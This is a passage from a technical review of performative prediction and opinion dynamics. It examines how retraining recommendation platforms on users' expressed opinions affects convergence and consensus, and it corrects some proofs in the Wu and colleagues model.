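The published proof takes a shortcut at this last step that leaves a gap. Wu and colleagues argue that when some people are fully stubborn, everyone else gives direct weight in Ψ to one of them, because the network is connected. That holds when K is infinite but can fail when K is finite. In a line of five people with a fully stubborn person at the left end and K = 1, the person at the right end gives weight only to themselves and their neighbour, and the stubborn person's opinion takes four days to reach them. After four days, every non-stubborn person's row has lost some weight to the stubborn person, so the powers of the non-stubborn block of Ψ still shrink to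 zero and the proposition holds.

They also describe Ψ as primitive for finite K whenever someone has α below 1 and nobody is fully stubborn. The chain is a counterexample when A and C have α = 1, B has α = 0.5, and K is 2. In the first round, A and C adopt B's starting opinion. In the second, B averages its starting opinion with theirs, which is now the same, so B ends each day with the opinion it began with. B gives no weight to A or C, so Ψ isn't primitive. The loop still converges because B's self-weight is positive.

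The proposition covers every β only if someone has α below 1. If everyone in the chain has α = 1 and β = 1, and K = 1, the rule reduces to f(t+1) = W f(t), and the predictions alternate forever, just as the opinions did without a platform. But predictions can sometimes converge even when nobody has α below 1. If A's β drops to 0.9 in the same example, A's innate opinion enters the update every morning, the spectral radius falls below 1, and the alternation dies out.

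### In what sense the limit is unique

Wu and colleagues call the equilibrium unique. This is fully true when ρ(ΨΛβ) is below 1, since only one set of predictions then stays unchanged under retraining, and the loop converges to it from any starting point.

When the spectral radius is 1, the limit can depend on the platform's first predictions. Suppose every β is 1, so that the platform's prediction completely replaces each person's innate opinion as the starting point of the day. The rule becomes f(t+1) = Ψ f(t), and any consensus is a fixed point. If f(1) equals the innate opinions, the chain with α = 0.5 settles at 0.65. If the platform had instead begun by predicting 0.2 for all three people, they would start at 0.2 and still express 0.2 that evening. Its predictions would be correct every day, although the innate opinions are 0, 0.8 and 1. The limit is unique only because Wu and colleagues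 specify that the platform begins with a correct reading of everyone's innate opinion.

If the platform instead begins with a guess and β is 0.99 for everyone, people's opinions still converge to their innate opinions. But the effect of a wrong first guess shrinks by only 1 per cent a day, so it takes about 230 days to fall by a factor of ten.

One person who ignores the platform doesn't always remove the dependence on the start. Wu and colleagues' appendix gives the formula with the inverse matrix for any case where nobody is fully stubborn, not every α is 1 and not every β is 1. There is an exception when K is infinite. Let A have α = 1 and β = 0, while B and C have α = 0.5 and β = 1. A always starts from the innate opinion but abandons it completely in each day's discussion, so it gets no weight in what anyone expresses. B and C are then a closed group, and ρ(ΨΛβ) is 1. B and C are in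 the same position as the oblivious people Parsegov and colleagues describe in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

### How fast the predictions settle

Proposition 2 shows that if every β is below 1, the distance to the limit is multiplied each day by at most the largest β in the population. This holds because person i's new gap is a weighted sum of everyone's old gaps, each first multiplied by that person's β. For example, if no β exceeds 0.9, the largest gap tomorrow is at most 0.9 times the largest gap today.

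When some β equals 1, that bound gives no information, and the speed depends on the eigenvalues of ΨΛβ. If the spectral radius is below 1, it is the long-run factor. If it is 1, the factor is the largest absolute value below 1 among the eigenvalues. The speed therefore depends on the whole network, and Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the person most susceptible to the platform governs the convergence is right only as a worst case. If only B follows the platform in the chain with α = 0.5, with β = 1, while A and C ignore it, ρ(ΨΛβ) is 8/12, the weight of B's starting opinion in B's own expressed opinion, and the gap shrinks tenfold in six days. If A and B both have β = 1 and only C ignores the platform, the factor is 0.864 and the same reduction takes 16 days.

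When everyone has the same β, the spectral radius is exactly β, so the bound is tight. The chain in the table, with β = 0.5, converges faster than the bound because of its starting point. A's distance from the limit goes from 0.453 to 0.103, 0.024 and 0.006, shrinking by roughly a factor of four each day rather than two.

The gap between the predictions and the limit follows the rule gap(t+1) = β Ψ gap(t). Because everyone has the same α, Ψ has the same eigenvectors as W. In the chain, its eigenvalues are 1 for the consensus piece (1, 1, 1), 1/2 for the difference between the ends (1, 0, −1), and 1/3 for the swapping piece (1, −1, 1). Each day multiplies these pieces of the gap by β, β/2 and β/3, so only the consensus piece shrinks as slowly as the bound allows. Ψ preserves the weighted average with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In the standard start, the first predictions equal the innate opinions,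 so every later set of predictions has the same weighted average, 0.65, as does the limit. The gap therefore has a weighted average of zero and contains no consensus piece, so in the long run it shrinks by a factor of β/2 per day.

The difference matters most when people follow the platform closely. At β = 0.9, cutting the gap tenfold takes 22 days from an arbitrary start and three days from the innate opinions.

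The factor of one half applies only to this chain with α = 0.5. For other networks in which everyone has the same α and β, the factor from the standard start is β times the second-largest eigenvalue of Ψ (in absolute value). When K is infinite, an eigenvalue μ of W becomes (1 − α)/(1 − αμ) in Ψ.

The first concerns groups with few links between them. W then has a second eigenvalue close to 1, and so does Ψ. With μ = 0.99 and α = 0.5, the factor is 0.99 × β, and the good start hardly helps, because opinions take a long time to spread from one group to the other through either the platform or the discussions.

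More stubbornness toward friends (a lower α) makes a discussion settle sooner, with or without a platform, but it makes the loop take longer to converge. A lower α makes Ψ more like the identity matrix, so each day's discussion changes opinions only a little and each retraining changes the predictions only a little. In the chain with β = 0.99, cutting the gap by a factor of ten takes one day when α is 0.9, four days when it is 0.5, and 20 days when it is 0.1.

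Wu and colleagues use this slower setting in their simulations. They took 2,163 connected users of the social network Pokec, gave most of them an α near 0.1 and a β near 0.9, and retrained the model 30 times, by which point the opinions had nearly stopped changing.

### The same question for other platforms

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers much more general cases than perfect prediction with people who average. Its condition involves three quantities. The sensitivity ε is a bound on how much the data respond to the model: the data produced by two models differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points of one must move to produce the other. The curvature γ is how sharply the error rises away from the best model, and the smoothness L is how quickly the slope of the error can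 change. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε is less than γ/L.

The argument compares two deployed models. The data they produce differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, so the slopes of the two error curves differ by at most Lε times that distance. If a curve has curvature γ, an error in its slope moves its lowest point by at most the error divided by γ. After retraining, the distance between the two models is therefore at most Lε/γ times what it was before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner then cite Banach's fixed-point theorem. By that theorem, if a rule shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor below 1, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting point.

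For squared error, γ equals L and the condition becomes ε < 1. Wu and colleagues calculate the sensitivity in their model as the size of Λβ times the size of Ψ, so the general theorem also implies that weaker platform influence means faster convergence. But it covers fewer cases than their own proposition. With distance measured as the largest gap for any person, Ψ has size 1 and the theorem requires every β to be below 1. With ordinary Euclidean distance, Ψ in the chain has size 1.03, and the theorem guarantees convergence only for a common β below 0.97, although the loop also converges at 0.98 and at 1. Unlike the general condition, the spectral radius takes account of who influences whom.

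Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail to converge when the error is a straight line instead of a curve. Let φ be the model in use and θ a candidate replacement, both between −1 and 1, and let the average error be a small positive number times θφ. The model 0 is stable. But from any positive φ the best replacement is −1, and from −1 it is 1, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond. Retraining can also alternate when the data change abruptly, as when voters turn out only if a poll puts support for the law below 50 per cent.

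One remedy is to train on data from several past retrainings, as Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) do in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. Their method converges on a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining, and faster than the limit they prove for methods that use only the latest data. Older data can help the underdog pollster, who swings between 70 and 30 per cent, because averaging the last two outcomes gives 50, which comes true. Plain averaging helps against swings of this kind, but it would only add delay to the slow, one-directional drift of a perfect-prediction loop with β near 1.

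### Several platforms retraining at once

People rarely use a single platform. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, study several predictors that all retrain at the same time on data they jointly influence. They define a *reflexivity matrix* Γ, whose entry in row i and column j limits how far a change in predictor j's model can move predictor i's best response, the model i would choose on the resulting data. If the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, simultaneous retraining converges to a unique stable set of models. The proof is similar to the one for opinions. It lists the distances between two possible histories, one entry per predictor, and shows that after each retraining the new list is at most Γ times the previous one.

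The perfect-prediction loop fits this framework if we treat each person's prediction as a separate predictor with squared error. Γ then equals ΨΛβ, and the threshold condition is ρ(ΨΛβ) < 1. When the spectral radius is exactly 1, their theorem no longer applies, and the closed-group argument is needed.

Earlier conditions for several predictors combined all the influences into one number, which can make them too strict. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of predictors arranged in a circle, each influencing only the next. With four predictors and an influence of 0.8, the earlier condition yields 1.6, which is too large to guarantee convergence. The spectral radius is 0.8, so retraining does converge.

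Adding platforms can still slow convergence. Suppose two platforms predict the opinion of the same person, who talks to nobody and starts each day from a mix of 10 per cent innate opinion, 40 per cent the first platform's prediction and 50 per cent the second's. If there were only the first platform and innate opinion made up the rest, the gap between the person's opinion and its fixed point would shrink each day to 40 per cent of its previous size. With only the second, it would shrink to 50 per cent. With both, the spectral radius is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the gap shrinks by only a tenth a day, because each platform learns from opinions that the other has already influenced.

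In models where people average, the weights on the predictions can't add up to more than 1, so the spectral radius can't exceed 1. For it to exceed 1, outcomes would have to react to predictions more than one for one. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems with a spectral radius slightly above 1, at 1 + ε, in which any predictor that learns only from its own data accumulates excess error in proportion to time, for a period of order 1/ε. No general guarantee can therefore hold above 1, but not every system above 1 has to fail. Mahrous and Di Pietro also acknowledge that Γ would be hard to measure. Its entries describe how one platform's model would change if another had deployed a different one, and events that affect both platforms can look like influence. Even below 1, a group of predictors may move away from its equilibrium before approaching it. The perfect-prediction loop can't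 do that, because its largest gap from equilibrium never grows.

Piliouras and Yu (2022) show in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that repeated predictions can become chaotic. Their predictors might be hedge funds that forecast a price from the same data and, by trading on their forecasts, push the price away from them. Each fund has an influence proportional to its capital, and each repeatedly adjusts the weights in its model by a step that depends on its recent errors. A stable set of models exists, and it has the smallest total error. The models converge to it if the steps are small enough relative to the funds' combined influence. But for any fixed step size, a large enough combined influence makes the models chaotic. This is Li-Yorke chaos, which means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the sequences of models from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily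 close together but keep separating. It can happen with only two features in the data, and even with a single predictor if its influence is large.

This kind of chaos requires outcomes that move against the forecast, as happens when voters favor the underdog, and a reaction strong enough to overshoot. In Wu and colleagues' model, predictions pull people's opinions toward the predicted values, and every weight in Ψ is non-negative. Whether real audiences always respond this way is an empirical question, and the proposition would not cover a platform whose users reacted against what it showed them.

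### Giving up on a single model

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) obtain a guarantee without assuming anything about how people respond, by changing what counts as settling. They let the platform choose at random among several models, and call the mixture stable if no single model would have a smaller average error on the data the mixture produces.

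Regret is the difference between a learning method's total error and that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A method is called *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Farina and Perdomo prove that if one runs such a method for T rounds and then picks uniformly at random among the T models it produced, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret divided by T. Each model is fixed before its data arrive, so over many rounds the errors on the observed data average out to the expected errors, for the models used and for any rival, even though the data depend on the models. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method when the error is sufficiently curved, and its instability falls roughly as (log T)/T.

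Suppose the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast rises above 0.5. As with the voters who react to the poll, no single forecast is stable. A forecaster who starts at 0 and retrains only on the latest outcome publishes 0, 1, 0, 1 and is wrong by 1 every time. One who averages all past outcomes publishes 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, closing in on 0.5. This forecaster's average squared error falls toward 0.25, the best any fixed forecast could achieve on those outcomes.

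Allowing mixtures also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, when Lε/γ is above 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. A stable mixture is comparatively easy to find, and the result extends to several predictors.

The guarantee covers the platform's errors but not people's opinions. In the example, the forecasts approach 0.5 while the outcome keeps flipping between 1 and 0. A platform could satisfy this kind of stability while its users' opinions changed every day.

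## What perfect prediction does to opinions, and how stubborn people change the limit

With perfect prediction, the platform shows people content each morning that matches what they expressed the evening before, so it brings no new opinion into the group. Opinions still end closer together than they would without the platform, as long as nobody is fully stubborn. The table gives the limits for two networks of three people with innate opinions 0, 0.8 and 1. In the chain, A and C are friends only with B, and in the triangle, all three are friends. Everyone has α = 0.5 and the same β, and each day's discussion lasts until opinions settle.

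| β | Chain: final opinions | Chain: mean | Triangle: final opinions | Triangle: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350, 0.700, 0.850 | 0.633 | 0.360, 0.680, 0.760 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.453, 0.680, 0.787 | 0.640 | 0.450, 0.650, 0.700 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.597, 0.657, 0.688 | 0.648 | 0.563, 0.613, 0.625 | 0.6 |
| approaching 1 | 0.65 for all | 0.65 | 0.6 for all | 0.6 |

### Why opinions move closer together

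In a Friedkin-Johnsen discussion, a person with d friends ends at the average of the friends' final opinions and k copies of the person's own starting opinion, where k = d(1 − α)/α. B in the chain has two friends and α = 0.5, so k is 2. With a platform, a share β of the starting opinion comes from the prediction and the rest is the person's innate opinion. At the fixed point the prediction equals the person's final opinion, so including it in the average doesn't change the result. The average then needs only the friends' final opinions and k(1 − β) copies of the innate opinion. For B with β = 0.5 that is one copy, so B ends at the average of A's and C's final opinions and B's innate opinion: (0.453 + 0.787 + 0.8)/3 = 0.68.

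The loop therefore ends where a single discussion without a platform would end if each person's peer susceptibility were α/(1 − β(1 − α)) instead of α. For α = 0.5, this susceptibility is 0.67 when β = 0.5 and 0.91 when β = 0.9. The change is greatest for people who hardly listen to their friends. For α = 0.1, susceptibility rises to 0.53 when β = 0.9 and 0.92 when β = 0.99.

*How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026), an article by two of the model's creators, says that even perfectly accurate predictions strongly homogenise public opinion. In the model, the pull toward agreement comes entirely from friends, and the predictions weaken resistance to it. If everyone had α = 0, a perfect predictor would leave every opinion where it was, however large β was.

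### Variance and mean in regular networks

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), whose paper first appeared as *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, prove the pattern for regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of friends. If all people share one α and one β, both strictly between 0 and 1, the final opinions have the same mean as the innate opinions for every β, and the variance of the final opinions falls as β rises (Proposition 3).

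The proof splits the innate opinions into pieces, one for each eigenvalue λ of the daily discussion matrix Ψ. Suppose a piece ends at g times its innate size. At the fixed point it starts each day at (1 − β) + βg times that size, and the discussion multiplies it by λ. So g = λ(1 − β + βg), which gives

g = (1 − β)λ / (1 − βλ)

The consensus piece has λ = 1, so g = 1 and the mean stays the same. Every other λ lies strictly between −1 and 1, and the derivative of g² with respect to β is then 2λ²(1 − β)(λ − 1)/(1 − βλ)³. This is negative unless λ is 0, so g² falls as β rises. In a regular network the pieces are at right angles, so the variance is a sum of their squared sizes and falls too. In the triangle, every piece except the consensus piece has λ = 0.4, and its g falls from 0.4 at β = 0 to 0.25 at β = 0.5 and 0.0625 at β = 0.9.

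The chain is not regular, and its mean rises from 0.633 to 0.65. Its average weighted by each person's number of friends stays constant, and the variance weighted in the same way must fall. The proof does not extend to the ordinary variance in irregular networks.

The paper's appendix is inconsistent about how peer susceptibility, α, affects the variance. One derivation concludes that the variance falls as α rises, but a sentence within it and a later lemma state the opposite. For long discussions, the variance falls. In that case λ = (1 − α)/(1 − αμ), where μ is the matching eigenvalue of the influence matrix W, and the derivative of λ with respect to α is −(1 − μ)/(1 − αμ)². The derivative is negative because μ is below 1, so λ falls as α rises, and a smaller positive λ gives a smaller g. In the chain with β = 0.5, A and C end 0.82 apart when α is 0.1, 0.33 apart when it is 0.5, and 0.05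 apart when it is 0.9.

This rule can fail when discussions are short. Suppose two friends with innate opinions 0 and 1 talk for one round, with no platform influence. With α = 0.5 they both end at 0.5, but with α = 1 they swap opinions and stay just as far apart.

### Consensus as β approaches 1

Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues does not require regularity. If every α lies strictly between 0 and 1 and a common β approaches 1, the final opinions approach a consensus in any connected network of mutual friendships. Wu and colleagues briefly explain that each prediction closely tracks what a person expressed, so disagreement shrinks with every retraining. In the chain, when β is 1, the gap between A and C halves each day, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. When β is 0.5, people partly return to their innate opinions every morning, which keeps the gap from shrinking below 0.33.

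Unlike the DeGroot model, the loop doesn't need a primitive network to reach consensus. In the chain with α = 0.5, the loop's opinions settle at 0.65 as β approaches 1, while opinions in the DeGroot chain keep swapping around that value forever.

### The balance rule and the value of the consensus

Let y be the weights, summing to 1, for which a day's discussion leaves the weighted average of opinions unchanged. In matrix terms, y is the left eigenvector of Ψ for the eigenvalue 1. At the fixed point, the starting opinions and the final opinions x̂ must have the same y-weighted average. Person i's starting opinion differs from their final one by (1 − β_i)(x_i* − x̂_i), so

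Σ y_i (1 − β_i)(x̂_i − x_i*) = 0

Each morning, people return part of the way to their innate opinions, and at the fixed point these returns cancel out when weighted by y. If everyone ends at nearly the same opinion c, the rule determines its value:

c = Σ y_i (1 − β_i) x_i* / Σ y_i (1 − β_i)

For long discussions, y is proportional to the number of copies k. Since i's final opinion is the average of the friends' opinions and k_i copies of i's starting opinion, k_i times the change in i's opinion over the day equals the sum, over i's friends, of the friend's opinion minus i's. Adding this up over everyone counts each friendship once in each direction, so the differences cancel and the total is zero. Discussion therefore preserves the average opinion weighted by k.

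With a common β near 1, the consensus is an average of innate opinions in which people with more friends and more stubborn people count for more. In the chain with α = 0.5, the weights are 1, 2 and 1, and the consensus is 0.65. If A's α drops to 0.1, A's weight rises to 9 and the consensus falls to 0.22. The length of discussions also matters when people differ in α. If the platform retrains after every round, the weights are d/α instead. With the same α values, A, B and C then have weights 10, 4 and 2, and the consensus is 0.33.

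Under this rule, the consensus also depends on how fast each person's β approaches 1. Suppose α is again 0.5 for everyone, and β is 0.99 for A and 0.999 for B and C. All three follow the platform almost completely, but each morning A returns to their innate opinion ten times as strongly as B and C return to theirs. The weights become 10, 2 and 1, and all three opinions end within 0.003 of 0.2, far from the 0.65 that a common β gives.

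The appendix does not show this dependence. It allows the β to approach 1 at different speeds, as long as the ratios between the values of 1 − β settle, and concludes that the limiting weights are the same as when every β is exactly 1. But the proof places all the values of 1 − β between two bounds and lets the ratio of the bounds approach 1, which is possible only if the ratios between those values also approach 1. Otherwise people still reach a consensus, but on a different opinion. A platform that knew only that all its users were highly susceptible could therefore predict that they would agree, but not which opinion they would agree on.

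### Fully stubborn people

A fully stubborn person corresponds to an infinite number of copies of their innate opinion, so no β below 1 reduces that opinion's weight. The platform predicts the innate opinion and the person repeats it in the evening, so their opinion never changes. If β is exactly 1, this happens only if the first prediction is correct. If it is wrong, the person will hold the predicted opinion even if all their friends disagree, and the platform will keep predicting it.

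Theorem 1 excludes fully stubborn people by requiring every α to be above 0. The table shows what happens in the chain when β is 1 for everyone, the first predictions are correct, and everyone who isn't fully stubborn has α = 0.5.

| Fully stubborn people | Final opinions of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | consensus at a weighted average of innate opinions |
| A | 0, 0, 0 | consensus at A's innate opinion |
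| A and C | 0, 0.5, 1 | lasting disagreement |
| all three | 0, 0.8, 1 | nobody moves |

When only A is fully stubborn, B's final opinion falls from 0.6 at β = 0 to 0.49 at β = 0.5 and 0.19 at β = 0.9, and C's falls from 0.8 to 0.66 and 0.27. Both reach 0 in the limit. Without a platform, the group would settle on 0 only if B and C had no attachment to their innate opinions. Several fully stubborn people who share an opinion have the same effect.

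When A and C are both fully stubborn, B's opinion falls from 0.65 at β = 0 to 0.6 at β = 0.5 and 0.527 at β = 0.9, and it approaches 0.5 as β approaches 1. In that limit, B's innate opinion of 0.8 no longer matters, and B's opinion equals the average of A's and C's, which is the random-walk average from the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

A perfect predictor can push people apart when some of them are fully stubborn. In one example, five people are in a line. The two at the ends are fully stubborn and hold opinions 0 and 1, and the three between them have innate opinions of 0.5 and α = 0.5. Without a platform, the three end at 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625. At β = 0.9 they end at 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73, and as β approaches 1 they approach 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The variance of all five opinions rises with β, from 0.106 without a platform to 0.125 in the limit. The predictions make people follow their friends more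 closely, which moves the outer two of the three toward opposite ends. Proposition 3 therefore requires everyone to be open to their friends, as well as accurate prediction.

### The same mathematics without a platform

When β is 1, the predictive loop is a series of discussions in which each begins where the previous one ended. Control theorists had already studied such chains without a platform. In *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, Tian and Wang (2016) considered a group that discusses a sequence of related issues and carries its opinions from one to the next. They call this path-dependence and give the example of keyboard layouts, where people's past choice of QWERTY constrains their next choice. Their daily discussion matrix is the same as the predictive loop's Ψ with unlimited rounds.

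Tian and Wang allow fully stubborn people, partly open people and people with α = 1. They prove that if nobody is fully stubborn, and every closed circle of influence contains a partly open person, the group reaches consensus over the sequence exactly when some partly open person can influence all the other partly open ones, directly or through others. In a connected network of mutual friendships, one partly open person is enough. The consensus result at β = 1 therefore extends to groups where some people have α = 1, which Theorem 1 leaves out. Those people's innate opinions have no weight in the consensus opinion, since k is 0 for them.

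In *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations*, Bernardo, Wang and colleagues (2021) modeled the decade of talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as a chain of Friedkin-Johnsen discussions. The parties defend their positions at every meeting, but the link between meetings allows an accord to emerge over many meetings.

In these models, people carry their opinions forward through their own memory. In Wu and colleagues' model, the platform's predictions carry opinions forward instead, and people who ignore the predictions start each day from their innate opinions. If those people kept the opinions they had reached, they would arrive at consensus without any predictions. The predictions therefore homogenise opinions only if people would otherwise return to their innate opinions between discussions. That assumption may be fair for a deeply held view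 on religion, but it is less obviously so for an opinion about a restaurant.

Stubbornness can also change from one discussion to the next. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models discussions that each end with a vote, whose result is the median opinion. People whose opinion is within a set distance of the result are partly open in the next discussion, and the others become fully stubborn. The paper proves that in a fixed, strongly connected network, opinions always settle, and that they reach a consensus if that distance is at least half the gap between the highest and lowest initial opinions.

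In one of its examples, four people hold 0 and one holds 1. Everyone gives equal weight to all five members, and α is 0.9 for anyone willing to compromise. If all five compromise from the start, they agree on 0.2. With voting, the lone dissenter is too far from the median to compromise in the first discussion and stays at 1, while the others move to 0.64. The dissenter is then close enough to the median to compromise, and everyone agrees on 5/7, or about 0.71. Temporary stubbornness therefore shifts the consensus substantially without preventing it. When some people stay fully stubborn forever, Wang and colleagues find that the others end at the weighted average they would reach with no attachment to their own opinions, which is also the limit of the predictive loop at β = 1.

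### People who ignore the platform

Being stubborn toward friends and ignoring the platform both protect a person's innate opinion to some degree, but their effects differ. Suppose everyone in the chain has α = 0.5, A ignores the platform (β = 0), and B and C have β = 1. The balance rule then has only one non-zero term, A's, so A's final opinion must equal A's innate opinion, and the only fixed point is a consensus at 0. If B alone ignores the platform, everyone ends at 0.8, and if C alone does, everyone ends at 1.

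The person who ignores the platform is swayed by friends in every discussion and ends the first day well away from their innate opinion (A ends it at 0.35). But they start from their innate opinion again each morning, while the others start from wherever the discussion left them. Over many days the others converge to that person's innate opinion, though slowly, with the gap shrinking tenfold every 16 days.

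A second person who ignores the platform prevents this. If A and C both have β = 0 and B has β = 1, the final opinions are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. B ends with the same opinion as if A and C were fully stubborn, but A and C each move a quarter of the way toward the other's initial opinion. If A is fully stubborn and C ignores the platform, the final opinions are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

The number of remaining copies, k(1 − β), covers all these cases for long discussions. It is zero for people with β = 1 who are at least partly open, positive for partly open people with a lower β, and infinite for fully stubborn people. If only one person has any copies left, everyone ends at that person's innate opinion. If two people with different innate opinions have copies left, they cannot reach consensus, because it would have to equal both opinions. If β is close but not equal to 1, everyone has a few copies left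 and the disagreement is small but permanent.

### People who only average

Appendix B treats the DeGroot case, in which everyone has α = 1. Proposition 6 assumes a primitive network and unlimited discussion. Each day's discussion ends in consensus, so no disagreement is left for the platform to remove, but the platform can still change what people agree on. If W is also doubly stochastic, meaning that its columns as well as its rows sum to 1, the final consensus is

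d* = Σ (1 − β_i) x_i* / Σ (1 − β_i)

when at least one β is below 1, and the plain mean of the innate opinions when every β is 1. In the triangle with β = 0 for A and 0.5 for B and C, the group agrees on 0.6 on the first evening. The next morning A starts from 0 again, B from 0.7 and C from 0.8, so they agree on 0.5, then on 0.467, and in the limit on 0.45. With a common β the consensus stays at 0.6.

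Wu and colleagues state in their main text that the variance is also zero for discussions of limited length. This is not true when β is below 1. If the three people in the triangle have α = 1 and β = 0.5 and talk for only one round a day, they end at 0.72, 0.56 and 0.52. Each person adopts the average of the other two's starting opinions, so A, whose innate opinion is the lowest, ends with the highest. Pure averaging produces consensus only if discussions are long or β = 1.

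### Simulations on Yelp and Pokec

Wu and colleagues also simulated the loop on two real networks. The first contains 1,789 connected users of the review site Yelp who had all reviewed the same restaurant, Acme Oyster House. Each user's innate opinion is the star rating from their review, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second contains 2,163 connected users of the social network Pokec, where profiles include a free-text field about smoking. The researchers used a sentiment score for this text as the innate opinion.

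They compared four predictors: perfect prediction, the mean of the observed opinions, linear regression with results clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The last two use features that a language model extracted from users' profiles. For all except perfect prediction, the platform observes the opinions of 80 per cent of users and predicts those of the other 20 per cent.

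In the standard setting, each discussion lasts 100 rounds and the platform retrains 50 times. The researchers drew each person's α and β from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, then clipped the values to the range 0.01 to 0.99. With α = 0.9, discussion alone removes most disagreement. In a regular network, one long discussion shrinks a component of the innate opinions with μ = 0 to a tenth, and its contribution to the variance to a hundredth.

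For the runs over time, the researchers set every β to 1. Opinions converged under all four predictors, and the variance fell to approximately zero. The theory already implies this for perfect prediction, since nobody in the simulation is fully stubborn, so only the results for the other three predictors are new evidence. The researchers also gave everyone the same β under perfect prediction and varied it from 0 to 1. The variance of the final opinions fell steadily as β rose. This result doesn't require a regular network, and the Yelp network is not regular. On Pokec, a little variance remained at β = 1 because the researchers stopped after 50 retrainings. In further runs, the variance also fell as α rose, which agrees with the corrected sign.

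The simulations use real friendships and opinions, but the influence is assumed. The researchers chose the susceptibilities and the averaging rule, and the calculation doesn't use the users' later opinions. Even the innate opinions are approximate, because Yelp users can see other people's ratings before writing their own, and a rating may already reflect the influence that the simulation then adds. The simulations show that the result doesn't depend on a regular network or on perfect prediction. They don't support the ELLIS article's stronger claim that the model exposes a primary driver of unexplained homogenisation observed in networks. Supporting that claim would require data on how much real people's opinions move toward what a platform predicts for them.

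## A platform that sees only some people or pushes one person

Perfect prediction assumes that the platform observes everyone. Real platforms observe only some of their users and have to guess the opinions of the rest, and they may also have reasons to show someone a prediction other than their best guess. Wu and colleagues model both cases. When the platform observes only some people, strangers' opinions can influence people who ignore their friends. When the platform pushes one person toward a chosen opinion, the push also affects people who ignore the platform.

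### Guessing from the people the platform can see

Under the partial-observation rule, the platform still makes perfect predictions for the people it observes. For everyone else, it predicts the average of the opinions the observed people last expressed. It makes its first predictions by applying the same rule to innate opinions.

An unobserved person who is fully stubborn expresses each evening the opinion they started with that morning. At the fixed point this is

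final opinion = (1 − β) × innate opinion + β × average opinion of the observed people

Proposition 4 follows from this. If β is above 0, a change in one observed person's innate opinion changes the average, which changes the final opinion of even someone who listens to nobody. Suppose C in the chain is fully stubborn and unobserved, A and B have α = 0.5, every β is 0.5, and each day's discussion lasts until opinions settle. C then ends at 0.78, but would end at 0.96 if A's innate opinion were 1 instead of 0, although A and C aren't friends.

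The ELLIS Institute Tübingen article illustrates such a link with online shopping. Someone looks at five products and buys a laptop, and a stranger who looks at the same five the next day gets a recommendation for that laptop.

The link transmits only opinions that still affect the fixed point. If A has β = 1 and B has a lower β, A's innate opinion gradually stops influencing the loop, so changing it has no effect on C.

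### The platform as an extra node

To prove their consensus result, Wu and colleagues add a node to the network that represents all the unobserved people. Every observed person influences this node, because the platform averages their opinions. The node influences the observed people who have unobserved friends. Since the original network is connected, any two observed people can now influence each other, if necessary through the platform.

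When the platform observes only some people, a fully stubborn person can pass opinions between two friends without listening to either. Suppose B, the only link between A and C in the chain, is fully stubborn, every β is 1, and A and C have α = 0.5. If the platform observes all three, A and C hear only B's opinion of 0.8, and both end there. If it observes only A and C, it predicts their average, 0.5, for B. B adopts that prediction and repeats it to both of them, so they end the first day at 0.25 and 0.75. The gap between A and C halves every day, and all three end at 0.5.

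Theorem 2 generalises this example. If the observed people are all partly open and every β is 1, the whole population reaches consensus, even if some or all of the unobserved people are fully stubborn. In a workshop abstract, Wu and colleagues add that the consensus includes people with no connections in the network. When the platform observes everyone, two fully stubborn people with different opinions are enough to prevent consensus.

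### A stubborn person the platform can't see

Now suppose only C is fully stubborn, A and B have α = 0.5, and every β is 1. If the platform observes C, everyone ends at C's opinion, 1, just as everyone ended at A's opinion when only A was fully stubborn.

If the platform doesn't observe C, it starts by predicting 0.4 for C, the average of A's 0 and B's 0.8. C holds to 0.4 all day, and A and B end the day at 0.286 and 0.571. The next morning the platform predicts their new average, 0.429, for C. If A and B start a day at a and b, they end it at (9a + 5b)/14 and (4a + 10b)/14. The weighted average (4a + 5b)/9 stays the same from day to day, so the consensus equals it. From a = 0 and b = 0.8, all three end at 4/9, or about 0.44, regardless of C's innate opinion of 1.

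C is stubborn toward friends but completely open to the platform, and the result depends on this combination.

| Does the platform observe C? | β of A and B | β of C | Final opinion of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no | 1 | 1 | 0.444 |
| no | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| no | approaching 1 | the same as A and B | approaches 0.578 |

In the third row, only C returns partly to an innate opinion each morning, so everyone ends at 1, but the remaining distance takes about 100 days to shrink by a factor of ten. In the last row, all three return slightly to their innate opinions, and C's innate opinion has a weight of 2/9 in the consensus. C's opinion disappears only if C's β is exactly 1 and the platform never reads C correctly. If the platform read C correctly only on the first day, the group would end at 0.578 even with every β at 1.

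The platform therefore still influences C even though it doesn't see C. C has less influence on everyone else, because the platform no longer carries C's opinion from one day to the next.

### Sources that adapt and sources that don't

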